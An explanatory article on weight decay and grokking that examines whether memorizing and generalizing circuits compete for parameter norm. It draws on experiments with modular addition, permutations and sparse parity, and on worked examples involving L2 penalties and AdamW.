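# Weight decay and competition among neural network circuits for parameter norm

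## What are weight decay, circuits and grokking?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues) traces the penalty behind it to work by Tikhonov in 1943, and *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, 2020) dates its use in neural networks to 1987 or earlier. Much recent interest in weight decay comes from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets unseen examples right. Several researchers describe the change inside such a network as a competition between a mechanism that memorizes and one that generalizes for a limited amount of weight.

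### Weights, loss and the decay step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. For each input, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. The data loss measures the error on the training examples. In most grokking experiments it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. This slope is called the gradient. The method then changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate, η, scales the size of that step.

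Cross-entropy never reaches zero. Suppose a network chooses among 113 answers and the correct one has a logit 10 higher than each of the others. The network gives the correct answer a probability of 99.5 percent, and the loss is about 0.005. If the gap grows to 20, the loss falls to about 0.0000002. So the data loss keeps pushing towards larger logits, and usually towards larger weights, long after every training answer is right, although the push becomes very weak.

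Weight decay pushes the other way. The parameter norm of a network is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. The L2 penalty is (λ/2) times the square of that norm, where λ is the strength of the decay, and the total loss is the data loss plus this penalty:

total loss = L + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The slope of the penalty with respect to a single weight w is λw. One step of gradient descent on the total loss is therefore

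new w = w − η(∂L/∂w + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

In the second form, each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ), which gives weight decay its name, and then adds the update from the data loss. Every weight shrinks by the same fraction, so large weights lose more in absolute terms than small ones. A weight keeps its size only if the update from the data loss exactly offsets this shrinkage, which happens when −∂L/∂w equals λw.

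A weight receives no gradient if no training prediction depends on it. After n steps of weight decay, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of such a weight remains, and it halves in about 0.693/(ηλ) steps. The main experiment in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which gives a half-life of about 693 steps. After 10,000 steps, less than one part in 20,000 of the weight is left. Another experiment that uses weight decay may shrink unused weights much more slowly. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the half-life is about 23,100 steps, and after 10,000 steps the weight still has 74 percent of its original size.

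This slow shrinkage may determine when grokking happens. Once a network fits its training examples, its weights can still move in some directions without changing any training prediction, and only weight decay moves them in those directions. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this case exactly for models that are linear in their weights and finds that the weights relax in a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). On modular addition, which is not a linear problem for the network, the delay Kim measured before generalization closely followed this scaling.

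### AdamW

The derivation above holds for plain gradient descent, but most grokking experiments use AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with large and small gradients therefore take steps of similar size. Adding an L2 penalty to the loss under Adam puts the term λw into both averages, and the division shrinks it most for weights with a history of large gradients, so those weights decay less than the others.

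*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which computes Adam's averages and step from the data loss alone. It shrinks the weights in a separate operation, so every weight decays at the same rate. Bjorck and colleagues later attributed the main practical benefit to this separation, since under ordinary Adam the gradient of the penalty can outweigh the gradient of the data loss in the shared averages.

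Three details matter for anyone who reads the grokking literature with these formulas in hand.

- Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no setting of an ordinary L2 penalty reproduces decoupled decay under an adaptive optimizer. An argument that treats weight decay as a penalty on the squared norm is exact for plain gradient descent and only approximate for AdamW. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, is enough to separate the two: in Kim's analysis, with a typical momentum of 0.9, an L2 penalty shrinks an unused weight about ten times as fast as decoupled decay of the same strength.
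- Conventions differ. Loshchilov and Hutter wrote the decay factor as (1 − λ), without the learning rate. On that convention λ = 1 would erase the whole network in one step, so the λ = 1 of the grokking experiments only makes sense with the factor (1 − ηλ).
- A tiny gradient is very different from none. Because Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, a weight whose gradient is minute but always points the same way still gets a step of ordinary length, and it can hold out against decay.

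### Circuits

A circuit is a set of weights that carries out an identifiable computation from input to output. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for mechanisms that run from the inputs to the logits. Each such circuit could produce answers by itself and has its own parameter norm. A memorizing circuit gives the right answers only on the training examples, while a generalizing circuit carries out a rule that also holds for unseen examples. Each term covers many circuits, since different sets of weights can carry out the same computation.

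Networks have no built-in boundaries between circuits, and researchers have separated them in different ways. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) divided circuits by neuron. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on a task whose answer depends on only three of 40 input bits. They then looked for the smallest group of neurons, ranked by the size of their incoming weights, that still gave the same predictions as the full network. After generalization, this group contained six or eight neurons. Nanda and colleagues separated the mechanisms by the wave patterns in the network's outputs, so the mechanisms may share some weights. The squared norms of circuits add up to the squared norm of the whole network if the circuits share no weights, but the norm of a single circuit is harder to define if they do.

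"Memorizing" is also a slightly loose word, because Merrill and colleagues found that networks learning addition scored above chance on unseen sums even before they grokked. The networks' accuracy matched the share of unseen sums that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped, and addition gives the same result in either order.

### Modular addition and the trigonometric method

The standard task in this field is modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. In addition modulo 113, you add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models, on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network receives the numbers as 113 unrelated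 symbols, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

They then took the trained network apart and found that it does the sum by rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and it does the same for b.
2. It combines these values with the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, which give the cosine and sine of the angle that belongs to a + b.
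3. For every candidate answer c, it computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113. This is largest, at exactly 1, when c is the correct answer.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies, and the total becomes the logit for c.

The last step is needed because a single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbor about −2, because all five waves peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

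The evidence for this reading is strong. A sum of the five waves accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies, the loss rose significantly, and when they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since explained how single neurons contribute in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron settles on one frequency and gives a noisy signal, and the noise mostly cancels when the signals of many neurons are added together. In the paper's idealized version of the network, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, but only half as high as the peak at the correct answer.

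### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the delay. They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 weights, to fill in the blanks of tables for operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered almost all training examples correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right.

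Networks took much longer to generalize when they had less data. On one permutation task, when the training set was between 25 and 30 percent of the table, removing a further 1 percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, the gap between fitting and generalizing tended to close. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most of the other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. Decay towards the initial weights instead of zero also helped, though somewhat less, which is hard to reconcile with any account that relies on small weights alone.

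Most runs in the same paper used AdamW with λ = 1, but the million-step example used Adam with no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularization. However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay and with a norm that keeps rising. Weight decay clearly promotes grokking in many set-ups, but whether grokking requires it is in dispute.

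### The claim of competition

According to Varma and colleagues, the network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is quicker to learn. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly but is more efficient, producing larger logits for the same parameter norm. Under weight decay, norm is then "reallocated" from the first circuit to the second, and test performance rises. They also write that the two circuits compete when the size of the training set makes them about equally efficient. Merrill and colleagues had already interpreted grokking as competition between two largely distinct subnetworks, after finding that a few neurons grew rapidly in norm around the time of grokking while the rest slowly decayed. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) still summarizes the theory as competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, driven by weight decay.

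He and colleagues also explain grokking by competition, but they mean competition between two forces that act on the whole network, the reduction of the data loss and weight decay. This kind of competition doesn't require one part of the network to compete with another.

The doubt about the stronger sense comes from comparisons with conflict among genes within a genome. A gene variant that harms an organism can still spread by getting into more than half of the organism's eggs or sperm. In *Genes did misalignment first*, Holly Elmore speculatively compares such genes to circuits that resist being rewritten by gradient descent.

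The formulas for weight decay do not obviously imply that circuits compete for norm. The L2 penalty is a sum with one term per weight, and how fast a weight decays does not depend on the size of any other weight. If the growth of a generalizing circuit weakens a memorizing one, it must do so through something else, most likely the data loss, which both circuits help to lower. The question is whether the parts of a network compete for norm or whether a single penalty, applied to all of them at the same rate, determines which circuit remains.

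## What is removed during the cleanup phase of grokking?

Nanda and colleagues call the last phase of grokking, when test error finally falls, "cleanup". In their account, the network already contains a working circuit for modular addition by then, and weight decay removes what is left of memorization. Other researchers have found a similar sequence on other tasks, but their results differ on what happens to the memorizing weights.

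### Restricted loss and excluded loss

The finished network in the main experiment adds numbers using waves of five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to study earlier versions of the network. They split each version's logits into 12,769 waves, which is also the number of possible input pairs, and then computed the loss with some of those waves removed.

- Restricted loss keeps a constant and the 20 waves that make up the cosine and sine of the summed angle at the key frequencies, and deletes the rest. It is low if the trigonometric method can give the right answers alone.
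- Excluded loss deletes the key frequencies and keeps the rest. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training examples only, where it is low if the network can get them right without the trigonometric method, which at this stage means by memorization.

The method assumes that memorized answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies because they follow no regular pattern, so deleting a handful of frequencies should hardly affect them. The measures can also be computed only after the network has finished training, because nobody knows the key frequencies until then.

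### The three phases

The network processed all its training examples at every step, so one epoch (a full pass through the training data) is also one step.

Memorization lasts until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. The network is fitting the training examples without using the key frequencies.

Circuit formation runs from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training loss and test loss are flat during this phase, but excluded loss rises, and restricted loss and the sum of squared weights start to fall. The network gradually relies less on memorization and more on the trigonometric method to answer the training examples.

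In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, test loss drops suddenly and the sum of squared weights drops sharply. Restricted loss continues to fall, and excluded loss levels off. The weights become much more concentrated in a few frequencies.

The generalizing circuit therefore forms well before test error falls. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this with accuracy as well as loss. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, the network got unseen sums right earlier in training than it did with its full logits, because the rest of its output had been causing wrong answers.

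The excluded loss also suggests that "cleanup" is a slightly misleading name. Excluded loss rises during circuit formation and has stopped rising by the time of cleanup. By this measure, the network loses most of its ability to fit the training examples by memorization before cleanup begins. Cleanup removes a remnant of this memorization that no longer helps much on the training examples but still interferes with predictions on unseen ones.

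The half-life of an unused weight allows a rough check on this. At this experiment's settings, a weight without any gradient shrinks to about 1/3,000 of its size over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. If the memorizing weights had become idle at the start of that phase, they would have nearly vanished by epoch 9,400. Something was still spoiling the answers to unseen sums then, so the data loss must have kept renewing these weights for much of the phase. Over the 4,600 steps of cleanup, an idle weight shrinks to about 1 percent of its size. This is consistent with the data loss no longer renewing the memorizing weights, but doesn't prove it.

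Four more runs from different random starting weights went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but they formed their circuits and cleaned up at different times. In each of the four, deleting the key frequencies from the finished network made it worse than guessing, and deleting everything else improved it.

### Permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) repeated the analysis on a different kind of task. Its main network learned to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Given two of the 120 permutations, it had to output the one that has the same effect as applying them in sequence. The network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. Modular addition is a special case of this method in which the matrices are rotations.

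The trained network used two families of matrices, which take up 17 of the 128 dimensions of its hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues kept only these 17 dimensions to compute restricted loss and removed them to compute excluded loss. For restricted loss, they explicitly assume that memorization isn't concentrated in any particular part of the hidden layer.

The same phases appeared on a much longer timescale. Memorization lasted until epoch 2,000, circuit formation until epoch 87,000, and cleanup until epoch 120,000. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorization, fell smoothly while the circuit formed, and fell sharply during cleanup.

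One run from another random start grokked twice. Its test loss fell, levelled off around epoch 100,000 while the network learned another family of matrices, and then fell again. Chughtai and colleagues interpret both falls as cleanup, so removal can apparently happen in stages, with circuit formation in between. They also trained networks on seven groups (systems of operations that can be combined in this way, including modular addition). For those networks they report only the final values of the two measures, which support the claim about the finished circuit but not the timing of the phases.

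### Growing and shrinking neurons

The sparse parity experiment of Merrill and colleagues shows removal more literally. In this task, every input value is +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three particular inputs. They traced the norms of three groups of neurons back through training: the six or eight that reproduce the finished network's predictions, all the others, and a random group the same size as the first.

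The average norms of the three groups were similar until shortly before grokking. Then the norm of the small group rose sharply while the others kept decaying. At the same time, the small group by itself began to match the full network's predictions on the test set, and the remaining neurons got worse at matching them. Plots of single neurons show that the ones most active during memorization grew slightly before grokking and then died out. The pattern held with weight decay ten times weaker and on a harder version of the task with four relevant values.

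Merrill and colleagues chose these neurons for their large incoming weights at the end of training, so the group was bound to have grown relative to the rest. This explains some of the contrast, but not why so few neurons are enough or why their growth coincides with the improvement on the test set.

Weight decay only shrinks weights, so the growth must come from the data loss. Merrill and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is zero and gives no gradient for an example once the network's output is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. If the small group was growing, some training examples must have been short of that margin, either because weight decay had pulled their outputs back below it or because they had never reached it.

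*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) describes a similar thinning out in a network trained on a task from the physics of magnetism. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while the network grokked, a substantial fraction of its neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero.

### Deleted, outvoted or converted?

Cleanup seems to delete neurons in sparse parity networks, but it leaves few dead neurons in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues could explain most of the activity of 433 of their network's 512 neurons with a single frequency each, and in the permutation network 126 of 128 neurons belonged to one of the two families of matrices. The generalizing circuit therefore uses nearly the whole network, so either the memorizing neurons changed their function or memorization was never in separate neurons.

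Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, made memorization visible by adding wrong answers to the training data. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using half of all pairs, and replaced 35 percent of the training answers with random ones. No rule can predict these wrong answers, about 1,650 in all, so the network can only reproduce them by memorizing. In an ordinary grokking experiment, the memorizing and generalizing circuits give the same answers on the training examples, so those answers don't show which circuit produced them.

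Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and also got nearly all of the unseen sums right. To find which neurons produced each behavior, Doshi and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate in a few frequencies. The neurons fell into two clusters, one with regular, wave-like weights and one without. When the researchers deleted neurons starting with the least regular, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still added correctly. When they started with the most regular, it could no longer solve unseen sums but still reproduced the wrong answers.

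Besides memorizing, the irregular neurons in networks with little or no weight decay cancel some of the noise that the regular neurons produce.

With weight decay of λ = 15, training accuracy settled at around 65 percent while test accuracy reached 100 percent. Training accuracy was lower because the network gave the true sums for the corrupted examples, which counted as errors. The network first grokked with high accuracy on both sets, and only later stopped reproducing the corrupted labels. By the end, almost no irregular neurons remained.

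At an intermediate weight decay strength of λ = 5, the generalizing neurons partly overrode memorization. For a corrupted example, the logits had two peaks, one at the wrong answer from the training set and one at the true sum. The wrong answer had the higher peak without decay, the two were about equal at λ = 5, and the true sum had a clearly higher peak at λ = 15. When Doshi and colleagues deleted regular neurons, the ones that generalize, from the λ = 5 network, it reproduced more of the wrong answers than before, so the network had still stored memorized answers. At λ = 15 the same deletion brought back very few wrong answers, so the memorized answers were mostly gone at that strength.

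Memorization can also outweigh generalization in a network's output. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made 80 percent of the labels wrong and found that a generalizing structure still formed inside the network, although the need to fit the wrong labels suppressed its effect on the output. They recovered near-perfect test accuracy by picking out the right frequencies. Dividing the network into a generalizing part and a memorizing part worked less well, which indicates that the structure was spread across neurons. The division into two kinds of neurons that Doshi and colleagues found may therefore not hold under heavier label noise.

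Doshi et al. conclude that weight decay converts memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Their evidence is that histograms of all 500 neurons shift towards regular weights during grokking, and shift further in networks with stronger decay. Since the number of neurons is fixed, many must have become regular during training. He et al. also saw weight decay bring each neuron closer to a single frequency as test loss fell.

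But a histogram does not track individual neurons, so it would look the same if a neuron shrank almost to zero and then grew back with new weights. The measure of regularity also ignores size, so a tiny neuron with regular weights counts as much as a large one. The difference between conversion and replacement may be small at these settings, because even a "converted" neuron soon loses most of its old weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 15, weight decay removes 15 percent of a weight at every step, and about 99 percent within 28 steps unless the data loss rebuilds it.

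### The forgetting phase

At λ = 20, the network first behaved as it had at λ = 15, with perfect test accuracy and about 65 percent training accuracy. Weight decay then reduced both accuracies to chance, as the norms of the weights fell towards zero. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting.

They suggest an explanation based on the gradients. The network in this experiment squares the input to each neuron, so its output depends on products of three weights. The size of the gradient depends on the weights and on the remaining error. Near a generalizing solution, the error is almost zero, and the remaining gradient becomes very sensitive to the size of the weights. As the weights shrink, the gradient that should restore them shrinks faster. Networks that had only memorized the training data seemed unaffected.

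Forgetting depends heavily on the set-up. It occurred only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and it disappeared when Doshi and colleagues used ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and block negative ones. It also disappeared when they replaced the squared-error loss with cross-entropy, the loss used in most grokking experiments. Still, forgetting shows that weight decay does not selectively remove memorization. Any circuit survives only as long as the data loss restores it quickly enough to offset the decay.

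### Splitting each update into gradient and decay

Under AdamW, researchers can record how much of each change in the weights comes from the gradient and how much from decay. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) did this for two small transformers, one trained to track how deeply brackets are nested and the other to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. At each point in training, Xu looked for what he calls the spectral edge, the direction in which the attention weights had moved most over five successive updates.

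Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98 percent of the movement along this direction on the bracket task and 89 percent on the command task, measured by squared size. At grokking, these shares fell to 5 percent and 0.2 percent, and weight decay supplied the rest. The gradient and weight decay also pushed the same way along this direction, though they opposed each other in other directions, as usual.

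This fits the idea that learning comes first and compression afterwards, but the switch is not always permanent. Late in training on the bracket task, the gradient's share was back at 87 percent. The measurement covers only one direction in the attention weights, and it doesn't show whether the shrinking weights belonged to a memorizing circuit. Xu describes the link between the alignment of the two forces and grokking as correlational.

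Xu then switched off weight decay after the bracket network had grokked. Test accuracy was 97.3 percent, compared with 98.2 percent when decay continued, and the parameter norm grew to 40.4 instead of 15.3. He concludes that decay drives the compression after grokking rather than generalization itself. However, none of his networks grokked when trained without decay from the start, so decay did matter for reaching generalization. The intervention shows that the network didn't need decay to suppress memorization once it had generalized. This makes sense if the data loss is by then so low that memorizing would barely reduce it.

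Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) proved in *ExPLAIND* that the output of a network trained with AdamW equals its output at the start, plus a contribution from every training example at every step, plus a contribution from weight decay at every step. When they applied this decomposition to a transformer that grokked modular addition, the results agreed with the existing account of the earlier phases but differed on the last one. In that phase, the input and output layers aligned with a central mechanism that the network had learned after memorization. On this reading, part of what looks like removal is the outer layers adjusting to a circuit that already exists.

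### Order and cause

These curves show the order of events, but not that weight decay removes the memorizing circuit or that the generalizing circuit displaces it. The curves of Nanda and colleagues are consistent with at least two mechanisms. As the generalizing circuit takes over producing the training answers, the data loss may give the memorizing weights less and less gradient, so weight decay shrinks them. Alternatively, weight decay may shrink the memorizing circuit first, and the resulting small rise in training error may then strengthen the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues explain that weight decay should favor the generalizing circuit because it is more efficient, but a time course alone does not test that explanation either. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), which does not rely on two competing circuits, proves that after memorization, training approximately minimizes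 the norm of the whole network while the data loss stays at zero.

Comparisons of training with and without weight decay give limited evidence about what removes memorization. In a network that Nanda and colleagues trained without decay, excluded loss never rose. They infer that the generalizing circuit did not form. If so, the experiment shows that decay matters for forming the circuit, but it doesn't test whether decay also removes memorization once the circuit has formed. *When Data Falls Short* reports grokking without decay, which casts doubt on whether decay matters even for forming the circuit.

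Weight decay might also work by raising the effective learning rate, since an update of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that this effective learning rate, not the norm itself, is responsible for grokking. The researchers found that networks generalized quickly and consistently when they periodically reset the norm, and that they could trigger grokking at chosen moments by suddenly increasing the effective learning rate.

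Networks also commonly compress without grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. In seven runs that memorized the training data but never generalized, the effective rank of one matrix still fell by 15 to 23 percent. A network that is getting simpler is therefore not necessarily replacing one circuit with another.

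Direct interventions on the balance between gradient and decay are more informative. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed this balance for individual neurons in networks trained on addition modulo 31, using a version of Adam that adds the decay to the gradient. Scaling a neuron's gradient and decay by the same factor produced the same circuit as ordinary training, so the paper concludes that its steering method works through the ratio between the two. When a neuron's gradient is small compared with its decay, the neuron still takes a full-sized step, which mostly shrinks its weights. In these experiments, the circuit became concentrated during the delay before grokking, as the generalizing computation formed, and not in a separate phase afterwards.

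## Is there a fixed amount of norm for circuits to share?

With plain gradient descent, weight decay does not fix the total norm available to circuits. The L2 penalty adds λ/2 to the loss for each unit of squared norm, so a network's norm can grow as long as the data loss falls by more than the penalty rises. One circuit can therefore use more norm without another using less.

For example, suppose two circuits handle different training examples. Each has a strength w, which is the size of its output, and its own data loss of ½(1 − w)². At strength 1, the first circuit has a squared norm of 1 and the second has a squared norm of 4. If the total squared norm is fixed at 1, the first circuit could reach strength 1 on its own. With both circuits present, the total data loss is lowest when the first has a strength of 0.69 and the second 0.36. Under a weight decay penalty with λ = 0.1 instead of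 a fixed total, the first circuit settles at 0.91 whether or not the second exists.

The price has this property because the L2 penalty has a separate term for each weight, and the two circuits use separate weights. If two circuits a and b overlap, so that each weight is the sum of a contribution from a and one from b, the squared norm has a cross term:

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b

The term a·b multiplies the two circuits' contributions to each weight and adds up the products. If both circuits add 1 to the same weight, its square is 4, whereas two separate weights of 1 have squares that add up to 2. Each circuit then increases the weight decay penalty for adding the other. Contributions with opposite signs reduce it. The cross term is nearly zero for unrelated directions. With 400,000 weights, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 0.0016. Circuits that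 learn from the same examples may be more closely related than random directions.

The idea of a fixed total comes partly from Varma and colleagues, who describe "a fixed parameter norm" moving towards the generalizing circuit as the training set grows. However, they did not hold any network's norm constant; they grouped finished training runs by final norm and compared runs within each group. Their theory balances the data loss against weight decay for each circuit separately, without fixing the total norm. In one run they examined closely, the correct-answer logits of both circuits rose between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the norm of the whole network fell. The logit measures are rough, but this result is hard to reconcile with two circuits dividing a fixed total.

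### When a price and a budget agree

A penalty on the norm and a fixed limit on it can still produce the same network. Suppose a network has the lowest possible total loss for some penalty strength λ, and call its squared norm B. It also has the lowest data loss of any network with a squared norm of B or less, because a network within that limit that had a lower data loss would have a lower total loss too. In the problem with the fixed limit, λ is a Lagrange multiplier (up to a factor of two), which measures how much the data loss would fall if the limit were raised slightly.

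Weight decay with a fixed coefficient differs from a constraint that fixes the total norm in how it responds when something else changes, such as the training data or the available circuits. With weight decay, the coefficient stays the same and the total norm changes, whereas the constraint holds the total norm fixed and the Lagrange multiplier changes instead.

The correspondence can fail in the other direction, because some limits have no matching penalty coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that a matching coefficient exists under standard conditions if the problem is convex, or bowl-shaped, which neural network training rarely is. Their counterexample minimizes cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. If a penalty of c·sin x replaces the limit, the minimum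 is at π/2 for every c below 1 and at 0 for every c above 1, so no value of c gives the point where sin x equals ε.

Mixtures of memorizing and generalizing circuits could lie on a non-convex stretch of the curve that relates norm to the lowest achievable data loss. If so, no value of λ makes a mixture optimal, and the best network would jump from one circuit to the other as λ rose. With a fixed limit on the norm instead, the best network would pass through the mixtures as the limit was slowly lowered. This argument concerns the best possible networks, which gradient descent may not find.

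### The coupling is in the data loss

Circuits on separate weights can still affect each other if they help to produce the same answers. Consider two circuits whose outputs add, with a target output of 1. This is an illustration and not a published result. The data loss is ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)². Circuit i has norm Pᵢ at strength 1 and norm Pᵢwᵢ at strength wᵢ, which assumes that its output is proportional to its weights (depth breaks this proportion). The total loss is

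½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (λ/2)(P₁²w₁² + P₂²w₂²)

If each strength moves down the slope of this loss, then

dwᵢ/dt = g − λPᵢ²wᵢ, where g = 1 − w₁ − w₂

The quantity g is the shared gradient, the push towards a larger correct output that the remaining data loss gives to both circuits. It is the only place where one circuit's strength enters the other's equation. A circuit stops changing when wᵢ = g/(λPᵢ²). With λ = 0.1, P₁² = 1 and P₂² = 4, the circuits settle as follows:

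| Circuits present | w₁ | w₂ | g | Total squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second only | none | 0.714 | 0.286 | 2.04 |
| First only | 0.909 | none | 0.091 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.741 | 0.185 | 0.074 | 0.69 |

Suppose the second circuit develops early, like a memorizing circuit, and settles at 0.714, where the shared gradient, g = 0.286, exactly offsets its decay. When the first circuit starts to grow, it supplies part of the output and g falls. The gradient no longer offsets the second circuit's decay, so that circuit shrinks to 0.185. Its squared norm falls by 1.90, while the first circuit's rises by only 0.55. Because the total isn't conserved, "reallocation" is only a loose description.

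One circuit displaces the other only when weight decay and the data loss act together. If weight decay is removed when the second circuit is at 0.714 and the first is still at zero, both grow until their strengths add up to 1, with the second at 0.857 and the first at 0.143. If the data loss is removed instead, both circuits shrink to zero, each independently of the other.

These equations describe gradient descent on the strengths. Gradient descent on the weights would divide the right-hand side by Pᵢ², which would alter how fast the strengths change but not the values in the table.

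A fixed limit on the norm would behave differently from a penalty in this example. Suppose the total squared norm may not exceed 2.04, the amount that the second circuit uses alone, and there is no penalty. As the first circuit grows, the second has to shrink slightly, but the data loss reaches zero at strengths of 0.302 and 0.698, and the circuits stop changing there. The penalty shrinks the second circuit much more because it continues to act after the network fits its data. Under cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, a fixed limit would also keep pushing the network towards the more efficient circuit.

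*The Geometry of Grokking* describes a similar example, a linear model that learns to add three numbers. The weights that perfectly fit its training examples form a plane. From four different starting points, the model's weights first reached this plane and then moved directly towards the point on it with the smallest norm, which is close to the correct weights of 1, 1 and 1. With a very small λ, the two circuits above similarly fit the target first and then move towards strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, the smallest-norm combination that fits it.

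### What AdamW limits

Most grokking experiments use AdamW, for which the L2 penalty is only an approximation. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges while using the full training set at every step, each final weight is at most 1/λ in absolute value. To a first approximation, no small change to the weights within that limit would lower the data loss. The proof requires that the learning rate never increases, that its sum over all steps is infinite, and that β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade from Adam's running averages of the gradients and of their squares.

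Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so a weight moves by at most about η per step on average, however large its gradient is. Weight decay shrinks the weight by ηλ|w| per step, which equals η when |w| = 1/λ, so |w| is capped at about 1/λ. At convergence, any weight below this cap must have no gradient left.

This result does not imply that circuits on separate weights share a fixed total norm, because one weight reaching its cap does not change the caps on the others. In a network with 400,000 weights, about the size Power and colleagues used, a cap of 1 on every weight would allow a parameter norm of up to 632.

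Varma and colleagues derived their theory from an L2 penalty but ran their experiments with full-batch AdamW, using η = 0.001, λ = 1, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.98. These settings satisfy most of Xie and Li's conditions, but convergence is less certain because the training loss kept fluctuating within a range in one of the runs that generalized only partially. Xie and Li also give a looser bound that doesn't assume convergence. At these settings, it allows a weight of about 1.56 instead of 1 if the weight's average squared gradient changes by a factor of a million during training.

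Xie and Li tested the cap on a small transformer trained on English text. The largest weight fell to about 1/λ or below with three settings of β₁ and β₂, but not with the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. The cap still predicted the largest weight well when each step used only half of the training set. Xie and Li expect very noisy gradients to keep weights below the cap, because the noise enlarges the number that Adam divides by.

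It would be going too far to conclude that AdamW puts no price on norm below the cap. In practice, Adam adds a tiny constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. If a weight w is completely at rest and its gradient has size G, the update and the decay cancel when

G/(G + ε) = λ|w|, which gives G = ελ|w|/(1 − λ|w|)

For a weight far below the cap, this is almost exactly the slope of an L2 penalty of strength λε. As the weight approaches the cap, the slope grows without limit. So AdamW at convergence combines a very small penalty with a cap. Xie and Li used an ε of 10⁻¹⁶ in their experiments, which makes the penalty even smaller.

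Suppose each circuit in the two-circuit example is a single weight. While the gradients are well above ε, Adam's division gives both weights equal gradient updates, and decay gradually makes the weights equal in size. The first circuit produces twice as much output per unit of weight, so the strengths approach 0.67 and 0.33, a ratio of 2 to 1. If the gradients are far below ε, the ratio is 4 to 1, as with the L2 penalty. In both cases, the second circuit loses most of its strength, and the circuits are still coupled through the data loss.

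AdamW can also favor a different circuit than an L2 penalty does. For example, one circuit might have a single weight that adds 1 to the output per unit of weight, while another has 100 weights that add 0.08 each. At a parameter norm of 1, the first circuit produces an output of 1 and the second produces 0.8. If Adam makes all 101 weights equally large, the second produces eight times as much output as the first. These calculations are idealized, but they show that AdamW may not select exactly for logits per unit of parameter norm.

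### Other optimizers

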